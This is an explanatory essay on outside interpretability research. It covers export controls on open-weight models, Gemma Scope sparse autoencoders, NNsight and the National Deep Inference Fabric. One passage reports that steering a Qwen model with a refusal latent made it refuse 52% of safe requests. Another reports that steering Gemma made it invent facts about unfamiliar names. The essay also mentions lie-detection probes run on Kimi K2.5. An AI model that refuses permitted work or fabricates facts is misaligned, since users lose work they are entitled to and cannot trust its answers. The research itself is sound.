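*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer for allegedly copying American models. Two measures that Amodei does favour, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), may matter more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who partly blame better defences against distillation for the delay to Zhipu's next flagship,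 GLM-5.5. An American rule that took effect on 19 November also limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

China might itself restrict the supply of weights. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster that gives the criteria for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. Models of any size would face restrictions if they were trained on data that the state classes as "important".

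The draft is fairly lenient toward open releases. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. If the post is right, DeepSeek and MiniMax got permission for open-source release within about a week. Still, a company that once published weights whenever it liked would have to ask permission first. GLM-5.5, at roughly 3 trillion parameters, would exceed the size limit.

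Most of these measures target the strongest models. The small Qwen models common in interpretability papers fall far below China's limits on size and compute, and they would probably be exempt under Amodei's tests too. Research on models near the frontier is therefore more exposed than the work outsiders do most often, which looks fairly safe. The exception is an Entity List decision, which applies to a company whatever the size of its models.

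### Whether research on donated models is independent

This dependence on companies suggests an objection to treating interpretability as an exception to industry's dominance. No university trained Llama or Qwen. If companies decide which models to release, when, and on what terms, then perhaps industry controls the subfield even though outside researchers write the papers.

This objection is mostly wrong about the findings. Meta had no say over what the Harvard team concluded about Alpaca, and couldn't have stopped anyone from repeating the experiment. Safety engineers who crash-test cars aren't part of the car industry just because they can't build a car. The objection is stronger when applied to which questions outsiders can study. They can probe and patch Llama 3.1 as they like, but they can't study how Muse Wonder works.

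Defenders of open weights can also point out that a company cannot withdraw weights it has released, the same fact Amodei complains about. The 2023 leak showed how fast copies spread. When Meta closed its new models in April 2026, researchers could still repeat every experiment on Llama. Users of closed models lack this protection. Constantin reports that in June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 switched off.

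One practical weakness in this defence is that somebody has to keep hosting the files. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that companies own all the main repositories. Google owns Kaggle, for instance, and Alibaba launched ModelScope. But anyone with enough disk space can keep a private copy, so a popular model is unlikely to vanish.

The more serious problem is that released models age. Fortune notes that all of Meta's models before Muse Spark answered instantly. Current models work through a problem in steps first, so researchers can't learn how a model reasons at length from an original Llama, even if they can keep their copy permanently. They could study this in 2025 because DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and of Llama versions it had trained on R1's reasoning. Findings about what the best models can do, or how they might deceive,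 go out of date much faster than a finding about how attention heads copy a fact from a document, which may stay useful for years because Wu and colleagues found similar heads in every model family they examined.

The field therefore needs a steady flow of new releases, but it doesn't depend on any one company for them. DeepSeek and Alibaba filled the gap when Meta stopped releasing weights, and nonprofits such as Ai2 would still release weaker models if every company stopped. But the companies' decisions are linked. Meta justified its return to open weights largely by the need to compete with Chinese ones, so if chip controls and defences against distillation slow Moonshot and Zhipu down, Meta will have less reason to release its next model.

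## Gemma Scope: sparse autoencoders trained by a company and used by outsiders

The Harvard team that steered Alpaca had to decide in advance to look for truth, and Arditi and colleagues had to do the same for refusal. Methods like these only reveal properties that researchers thought to test for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead breaks activations down into a long list of candidate concepts without using labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one means.

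SAEs are also much more expensive than probes or steering. Google DeepMind has trained thousands of them on its open-weight Gemma models and released them for free. Much of the outside work with SAEs therefore depends on a company having paid to train both the model and the SAEs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced the first release, explains that neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's activations, turned out to be active for many unrelated concepts. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. The usual hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm because few concepts matter at once. For example, a model needs relativity to answer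 a question about Einstein, but probably not to write an omelette recipe.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its first part, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, with one entry per latent:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Its second part, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of x from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The columns of W_dec are directions, and together they form the dictionary. The rebuilt activation is therefore a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions, plus a constant.

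In Gemma Scope, σ is a function called JumpReLU. Each latent has its own threshold θ, which training also adjusts:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

In this invented example, the activation has only two numbers, x = (3.1, 3.9), and there are three latents. The constants are zero, every threshold is 4, and the encoder scores each latent by taking the dot product of x and that latent's direction.

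| Latent | Direction | Score | After the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | (1, 0) | 3.1 | 0 |
| Capital cities | (0, 1) | 3.9 | 0 |
| Paris | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.98 | 4.98 |

Only the Paris latent passes its threshold, so the rebuilt activation is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), which is close to the original. Without the threshold, all three latents would contribute and the result would be about (6.1, 7.9), roughly twice the original.

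Training minimises this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active latents, called L0, multiplied by a penalty λ. If λ is 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Using France and Capital cities together would rebuild x perfectly, but with two active latents the loss would be 0.2. Training therefore favours a separate latent for Paris, even if the model itself represents Paris as a combination of the other two. In *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind the release, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) think it plausible that many of the extra latents in large dictionaries represent such combinations, but they don't know whether this makes the dictionaries less useful.

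There are other ways to keep f sparse. The first SAEs for language models penalised the total size of the latents instead of the number of active ones, which also shrinks the values of latents that ought to be active. OpenAI's TopK method keeps the K largest values and discards the rest, so every token gets the same number of latents. JumpReLU avoids both problems but is harder to train, because the number of active latents changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Developers have to substitute a smoothed estimate near the threshold.

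To work out what a latent means, researchers look at the passages where it is most active and try to spot a pattern. One Gemma latent is active on phrases like "hit the nail on the head" and "knock their socks off", so it apparently tracks idioms. Because there are millions of latents, researchers now leave most of this work to another language model, which writes a description of a latent. They test the description by checking whether a model can use it to pick out the passages where the latent is active.

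Two other measures assess the reconstruction. The first, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is the squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. The second is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructed activation replaces the real one. An SAE can do well on both without its latents matching the concepts the model uses. According to the papers on both Gemma Scope releases, the field has no agreed measure of quality.

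### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same two parts and a different target. It takes the activations that enter an MLP (the component Wang and colleagues left out of their study of GPT-2 small) and tries to predict what comes out:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

error = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

A good transcoder can therefore replace the MLP in an analysis. This helps because an MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of one concept on its output depends on everything else in the input. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers is linear, so doubling the earlier latent's activation doubles its contribution to the later one's score. Researchers build attribution graphs by adding up these contributions.

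*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two refinements. A skip transcoder adds a term, W_skip x, for the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents can capture the rest. A cross-layer transcoder lets a latent contribute to the outputs of later MLPs as well, so a concept that persists through several layers doesn't need a new latent in each. In a test on one prompt, both refinements reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the output.

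### Two groups in 2023

Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs build directly on decades of research on sparse coding. In the autumn of 2023, a group at a frontier AI company and a group outside these companies published influential applications of SAEs to language models within weeks of each other.

The outside group, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, was first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), they trained SAEs on small Pythia models. An automated test rated the SAEs' latents as easier to interpret than directions from older methods. The group also traced behaviour on the task about Mary and John to finer-grained parts than those methods could. Their budget was modest, and one member had a grant from the Long Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports individuals and small projects.

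At Anthropic, Trenton Bricken and colleagues used a tiny one-layer model that the company had trained itself. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI to GPT-4. Outsiders could read about the latents in those models but not examine them. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the Pythia study, was by then a co-author of Anthropic's paper on Claude.

Lieberum and colleagues noted that outsiders had good SAEs for small models, but that work on modern models usually covered a single layer, often in a model outsiders could not use.

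### What Google DeepMind released

Gemma Scope came out on 31 July 2024, and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Both include SAEs for a layer's attention output, its MLP output and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model family | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
| Full coverage | Every layer of the 2B and 9B models | Every layer of the 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models |
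| Partial coverage | Three layers of the 27B model | None |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | All five sizes |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Latents per dictionary | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Tools that span layers | None | Four-layer dictionaries for every model; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |

The first release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Most of the SAEs come in several versions with different levels of sparsity, which brings the number to over 2,000. Only a few layers have an SAE with a million latents. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 131,000 latents, but only three layers have one with a million.

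The first release has few SAEs for chat models, but SAEs trained on a base model can work nearly as well. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version's activations. Replacing those activations with the SAEs' reconstructions harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than using SAEs trained on the chat model itself. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base model's SAEs on conversations.

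They also changed the training. One penalty suppresses latents that are active too often, and with an aggressive version they could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Matryoshka training makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct activations well by itself, so general concepts tend to come first. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team, this helps with a known fault in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover.

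Anyone may use and adapt the SAEs under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, which is less restrictive than the licence for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In practice researchers need both licences, since an SAE is useless without the model whose activations it was trained on.

### What it would cost a university

Lieberum and colleagues report that the first release of Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement gives a similar amount, about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Training GPT-3 took around 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²². Training one copy of all eight Pythia models took about 4.4 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. If that copy cost around $400,000, Gemma Scope would have cost nearly $600,000 at the same price per operation. This is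 a rough estimate because Google used its own chips.

Storage would have been at least as large an obstacle. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $450,000 a month. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that recomputing the activations even once, instead of storing them, would typically cost at least ten times as much as 10 to 100 days of storage.

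Training a single SAE takes much less compute. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131,000-latent SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPU v3 chips. They trained most of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens, or nearly 2 million batches, which takes about 24 hours at that speed. That excludes the time needed to produce the activations, and such an SAE for Gemma 2 9B has almost a billion parameters. Many university groups could still train one or two, but they didn't have the resources for a full set covering every layer at several widths and levels of sparsity.

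Whether researchers need dictionaries for every layer depends on their question. One good layer may be enough to find a latent for refusal and steer with it, but tracing how a model gets from a question to an answer requires dictionaries for all the layers in between.

Gemma Scope 2 was larger again. According to Endigest, an automated news digest, Google DeepMind announced that it had stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as before, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Tools that span layers are especially demanding because the computation and memory needed for a simple implementation grow with the square of the number of layers. Even Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders, which are one such tool, only for the two smallest models.

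### Dictionaries from elsewhere

At least one university has produced a full suite. In October 2024 a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. It covers the same three points in each layer as Gemma Scope, across all 32 layers, adds transcoders, and offers two widths, about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. But it covers only one model and has about an eighth as many dictionaries as Gemma Scope.

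EleutherAI's training library computes activations as needed. According to the library's page, EleutherAI's *sae*, this lets it handle very large models and datasets without storing activations, but researchers who want to try several settings must recompute them each time. EleutherAI used the library to train SAEs for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 8.5 billion tokens, a similar amount of text to Google's. At one stage, its page for Llama 3 8B offered a finished SAE for layer 24 and unfinished ones for the other layers.

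Other researchers have used the library, now called sparsify, to train their own dictionaries. For example, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) used SAEs trained with its default settings on selected layers of two small Qwen3 models. Alibaba had not yet published any SAEs for Qwen3 at that point.

The start-up Goodfire released an SAE for a much larger model. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offers one SAE for each model. Goodfire had trained both SAEs for Ember, its commercial service for finding and adjusting latents.

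Alibaba's Qwen team followed in May 2026 with SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, covering every layer but only the residual stream. The team's report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), is mostly about using SAEs to build better models. In one case, a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, suppressed it, and got an answer in English. They also used latents in training to discourage language mixing and endless repetition. The team trained the SAEs on text from Alibaba's private collection, so outsiders can't repeat the process exactly.

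A second group at Alibaba, working with the Beijing Institute of Technology, used public text instead. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs trained on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models with 14 Nvidia H20 processors. The group finished every layer of the two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one, and listed the expense of training as a limitation. To try to make the 4-billion-parameter model refuse everything, they found a latent linked to refusal and added its direction to the model's activations. Refusals of unsafe requests on one benchmark rose from 69% to 95%, and refusals of safe requests rose from 3% to 52%. Both increases count as success given that aim, but a developer couldn't use this as a safeguard.

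Individuals also post SAEs on Hugging Face. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a recent Qwen model, and its maker built it mainly for a project on faster text generation. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of code, less than 3% of the smallest amount used to train any SAE in Gemma Scope. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* covers a single layer and was trained on about 50 million tokens.

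| Dictionaries | Maker | Model | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer, three points, plus transcoders |
| Goodfire's SAEs | Start-up | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer each |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Seven models, up to 35B | Every layer, residual stream |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Alibaba and a university | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Every layer of the smaller two, three points; nine layers of the 8B |
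| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Hugging Face user | Qwen3.8-27B | Every layer |

### SAELens

Because so many groups publish SAEs, researchers need a common way to load them. Most use SAELens, an open-source Python library that Joseph Bloom started as an independent researcher. The user names a release and an SAE, and the library downloads the weights along with a record of the model, layer and point they belong to. The user then runs the model on some text and passes the activations through the encoder to get a list of active latents. The user can also change a latent, put the rebuilt activation back into the model and see how the output changes. SAELens can also train new SAEs for models that have no published ones.

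Loading an SAE correctly takes care because developers prepare activations differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares 44 published SAEs, gives examples. Users of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs first have to subtract each activation vector's average from it and rescale the result. Google DeepMind's SAEs don't require this step because the company built the rescaling into the weights after training. If a user prepares the activations incorrectly, the SAE still produces a list of latents, but the list is meaningless.

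Google publishes with SAELens, an outside tool, in mind. The Hugging Face page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* labels it a SAELens release. Bloom and two colleagues also helped build the demonstrations of *Gemma Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents.

### What researchers did with Google's dictionaries

Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues, most of them at universities, used Gemma Scope to repair a biased classifier. The first version of their paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, appeared in March 2024 and used SAEs the team had trained on a small Pythia model. A later version added Gemma 2 2B. The team trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier relied on gender. The researchers listed the latents that most affected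 its answers, judged by eye which ones were about gender, and switched those off. After some retraining on the same biased data, the classifier did about as well on balanced data as one trained on balanced data. A probe for gender could have done part of this, but only if the researchers had known in advance that gender was the problem.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (November 2024), by Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and two colleagues, examined how Gemma 2 distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The researchers asked the model about athletes, films, cities and songs, sorted the names by whether it could state facts about them, and searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that separated the two groups. They found some that were active on familiar names of all four kinds and others on unfamiliar ones. When they strengthened an "unfamiliar" latent, the chat model refused to answer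 questions about people it could otherwise describe. When they strengthened a "familiar" one, it made up facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so this also supports Lieberum and colleagues' finding that such SAEs work on chat models.

A third use is to test the dictionaries themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether a few extremely large activations distort the usual scores. An SAE might reconstruct these well and everything else badly, and still get a good score on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For one Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, the FVU was 22.6% overall and 23.8% without the large activations, so they improved its score only slightly. Google DeepMind had left out the special tokens at the start of each text, where such activations are common, and this probably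 helped. Nobody could have compared suites this way if their makers had published only the scores.

It is hard to say how often people reuse the dictionaries. Hugging Face does not track downloads for the main Gemma Scope 2 page, and *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, one of EleutherAI's sets for Llama 3.1 8B, had 8 downloads in the month on record. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites SAE studies on subjects including unlearning, document retrieval and the filtering of training data, but in many such studies the researchers trained their own SAEs. ARENA, a course through which many newcomers enter the field, used the first Gemma Scope release and planned to switch to the second.

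### Whether this counts as outside research

The classifier study counts as outside research if that means research led by people not employed by a frontier developer. Google paid for the dictionaries but did not help choose the question or interpret the results. The study of familiar names is harder to classify. Its two lead authors were at universities in Barcelona and Zürich, but they had tested Gemma Scope before its release, and the other two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped create it. The paper is outside research if classified by first author, but joint work if having any company author is enough to make it so.

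A dictionary also shapes the findings more than model weights do, because Google DeepMind's choices of layers, widths and training text determine how much of Gemma an outsider can easily see. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several kinds of text and got the worst results on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. If a researcher finds few latents for Finnish grammar in Gemma Scope, the reason may therefore be how the SAEs were trained rather than what Gemma has learned.

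The company also has some influence over which questions outsiders study. Both papers end with long lists of open problems, including what fine-tuning does to a model's internals. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies that question using Gemma Scope 2. This is weak evidence of influence, since researchers were asking the question before Google listed it. Outside ideas also influenced what Google DeepMind paid to build. Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs for every layer partly so that people could apply the method of Marks and colleagues to larger models.

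The bigger risk is that the company loses interest. By the time Gemma Scope 2 came out, the team had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and university researchers were finding that simpler methods often did better in tests. Google has since released Gemma 4, which neither suite covers. Outsiders can train an SAE for one of its layers in a few days on hardware that many universities have. A full set for a new model would require a sponsor like Google or Alibaba, a university team as well equipped as Fudan's, or training on far less text.

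## NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: public access to large models

Even Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders only cover models with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and the first obstacle to studying them is fitting them into memory. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model takes up 2 GB for every billion parameters, and that memory has to be on graphics processors for the model to run at a useful speed.

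The table compares four models with two kinds of machine. One has four Nvidia A40 processors with 48 GB of memory each, or 192 GB in total, and is a reasonable stand-in for what a well-equipped university group owns. The other has eight H200 processors with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total. Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois, uses both kinds, according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*.

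| Model | Memory for the weights | Four-A40 machines needed | Eight-H200 machines needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 2,000 GB | 11 | 2 |

These are minimums, because activations and gradients also take up memory. Kimi uses a fraction of its weights for any one token, but different tokens need different weights, so all of them have to be loaded. Storing weights in 8 or 4 bits cuts the memory to a half or a quarter, but slightly changes the activations researchers want to study.

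The hardest step is moving from one machine to several. The researcher then has to split the model across machines, keep them synchronised and write interventions that work on pieces of an activation. In the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. The memo also describes his group's solution, a shared public service that keeps large models loaded and runs other people's experiments on them.

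### The gap between studied and available models

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, measured how far the models in interpretability papers lag behind the ones available. Most of the team worked at Northeastern, and Bau was the senior author. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field led by Javier Ferrando. They removed those without experiments, those from before 2019, and those that studied only closed models, custom models or models that were not transformers (the standard design for language models), which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Pythia does no better than chance. If a model had no published score, they estimated one from its size.

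The median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. The models in the papers also lagged in capability. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

The growing ratio means only that developers' models grew faster than the ones researchers studied, not that researchers moved to smaller models. The sample also depends on which papers one group of survey authors chose to cite. Counting only the largest model in each paper probably understates the gap, because in many papers most of the work uses a smaller one.

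Lack of memory can't be the whole explanation either. By 2024, some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored far above 40% and fitted on a single A40. Many of the researchers who used weaker models must have had other reasons, such as wanting Pythia's checkpoints or wanting to compare their results with earlier work on GPT-2. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say only that engineering barriers may be part of the cause, and they had an interest in finding that these barriers matter because they had built a service to remove them.

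### How NNsight works

NNsight is a free Python library for writing an experiment on one computer and running it on a model held by another. It extends PyTorch, the software in which most researchers already write their experiments. As the 2024 paper describes it, an experiment goes through six steps:

1. The researcher names a model. NNsight downloads an outline of it, with the names and dimensions of its layers but no weights, so even the 405-billion-parameter Llama poses no problem for a laptop.
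2. The researcher writes the intervention in PyTorch inside a marked block of code. Nothing runs yet. The layers' inputs and outputs are placeholders, and NNsight records each operation on them.
3. When the block ends, NNsight turns the record into an intervention graph. Its nodes are the operations and the values they use or produce. Some of its connections take values out of the model, and others put altered values back in.
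4. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to a server that already has the model loaded.
5. The server runs the model. When the computation reaches a layer that the graph refers to, the server carries out the recorded operations and then continues with the altered values. If the model is spread over several processors, it first joins the pieces of the activation together and splits them again afterwards.
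6. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph can't contain loops. For example, a researcher can't use the output of layer 40 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 finishes before layer 40 runs.

One of the paper's examples patches Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Louvre. The central part of the code, slightly adapted, is:

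```
with llama.trace([colosseum, louvre], remote=True):
    layer.output[0][1, 6] = layer.output[0][0, 5]
    scores = llama.output.save()
```

The first line starts a recording with both prompts and sets it to run on the server. The second copies an activation from the Colosseum prompt (number 0) into the Louvre prompt (number 1), at the last token of each landmark's name. The third requests the model's final scores. The copied activation switches the model's answer for the Louvre from Paris to Rome. To repeat the experiment on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the researcher only has to change the model's name. Without "remote=True", the same code runs on the researcher's own machine.

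The researcher could also have the server subtract the score for Paris from the score for Rome and return only the difference. With a large model, this can avoid sending gigabytes of activations over the internet for each prompt. The largest Llama 3.1 model produces about 4 GB of activations at the ends of its layers for a text of 1,000 tokens.

The library seems to have changed its method since the paper. The PyPI page for the *nnsight* version of 23 November 2026 describes code that runs alongside the model and receives the real values as the model reaches each layer. The user still writes a block like the one above.

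### What the measurements show

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 sentences of the Mary and John type. They compared running NNsight on their own server, which had four H100 processors, with using it to send requests to the shared service.

| Model | Loading, own server | Loading, shared service | Patching, own server | Patching, shared service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
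| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

The shared service saves loading time because its models are already in memory, but communication makes each batch take a little longer. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a researcher's own server catches up after about 114 batches, and a serious experiment can easily need more. So the service is mainly useful to people without such a server, since it offers little speed advantage to those who have one.

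Another test simulated up to 100 people using an 8-billion-parameter model at once. The typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users because the server handled one request at a time. The developers planned to run several users' requests together but had not yet built this.

Two earlier systems of this kind were Petals and Garçon. Petals spreads a model across volunteers' computers. For patching, it has to send activations to the researcher's machine and back, which made it much slower than NNsight in the tests. Garçon, an internal system that Anthropic described in 2021, lets staff inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster, but each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. NNsight's users can share one copy because their changes apply only to their own runs.

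### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The shared service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern $9 million for it in 2024, and Bau leads the project with four colleagues. The award-tracking site HigherGov's record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists $6.2 million committed by August 2025 and an end date of April 2028. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, also supported Bau and five of the paper's other authors.

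Northeastern builds the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the hardware. A June 2026 copy of the project's home page, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each on NCSA's Delta supercomputer. Together, the 32 GPUs have about 2,300 GB of memory. This is a small part of Delta, which has eight of the H200 machines and 100 of the A40 machines, according to NCSA's *Delta*.

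The same home page lists the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as "hot", and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". "Warm" presumably means that the service loads the model on request. The H200 machine can't hold both warm models at once, even with R1 at 8 bits per weight, so their users probably have to take turns. Another version of the home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also lists smaller models and an image generator, and says NDIF can load other models on request, including training checkpoints.

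Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded hardware to research and educational users who have an American affiliation or collaborator. The software is available worldwide, so a doctoral student in Amsterdam could install NNsight but would need an American collaborator to run Llama 405B on Delta. Users also need the model developer's permission if the developer requires it. People who don't program can use a browser version.

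There is little evidence of how much NDIF's public hardware is used. By June 2026 the project counted more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and it claims over 100 universities and labs and over 1,000 citations. These figures don't separate people who used the public hardware from those who ran NNsight on their own machines, and a paper can cite the project without using its tools. The number of papers that depended on the public hardware could be much smaller than 110.

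### TransformerLens, pyvene and newer libraries

Most interpretability researchers don't need a remote service, and several free libraries let them do similar work locally.

TransformerLens is the oldest of the well-known interpretability libraries. Neel Nanda created it in 2022 as an independent researcher, after leaving Anthropic and before joining Google DeepMind. Joseph Bloom, who later started SAELens, is its other listed author, and Bryce Meyer later took over its maintenance. It gives the parts of different language models the same names, so code written for GPT-2 needs little change to work on Pythia, but someone has to add support for each new type of model. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, it took 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, versus 6 or less for the other libraries, probably because it first converts the weights to its standard format.

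The second library, pyvene, comes from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford. Its users write a configuration that lists which parts of the model to change and how, and they can run pyvene on top of NNsight. Once the model was loaded, TransformerLens, pyvene and NNsight took almost exactly the same time to patch the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so researchers can choose based on convenience.

NNsight has a paid team, which is unusual for academic software. NDIF's staff page lists a principal software engineer, two research software engineers and an outreach manager. Paid staff may be important because new model designs appear every few months and someone has to keep the library working with them.

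In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the Technical University of Darmstadt that uses NNsight to combine recording, patching, probing and steering in a single pipeline. They tested it by repeating parts of earlier studies, including Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small. The same three Name Mover Heads had the strongest effects when patched one at a time. But replacing the outputs of all three with their averages barely changed the logit difference, which went from 3.48 to 3.52. This fits the earlier finding that other heads take over when the Name Movers are disabled.

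Their other demonstrations used Llama 2 13B and Gemma 2 2B. All three models fit on a single A40, though a tool built on NNsight could in principle have used a much larger model.

Researchers with their own cluster now have an alternative for the largest models. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) introduces a library, published through a British government code account, that adds probes and steering to vLLM, a program designed to run large models quickly. On one task with a 30-billion-parameter model, it was about 45 times faster than TransformerLens and 11 times faster than the version of NNsight that also uses vLLM, though a newer NNsight seems to close most of that gap on a single processor. In exchange for this speed, researchers get access only to the residual stream, so they can't patch individual attention heads as Wang and colleagues did.

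The developers used it to run three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, over 371 test conversations, in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 processors. These processors have less than 2,000 GB of memory between them, which is too little to hold the model at 16 bits per weight, so the developers must have loaded it at fewer bits.

### Whether public computing narrows the gap

NDIF raises the limit on the size of model an individual researcher can study. Someone with a single four-A40 machine can study a 70-billion-parameter model, while someone with only a laptop can hardly study a model that large. With a free NDIF account, either can now patch activations in a 405-billion-parameter model. NDIF doesn't help with closed models, because no public facility has their weights.

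It is much less clear that the field as a whole has moved to larger models. The survey's data stop in 2024, just as the service was starting, so they can't show whether it had any effect. The largest models on NDIF's June 2026 list were also getting old by then. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Kimi K2.5 would fit on the H200 machine at 8 bits per weight but not at 16.

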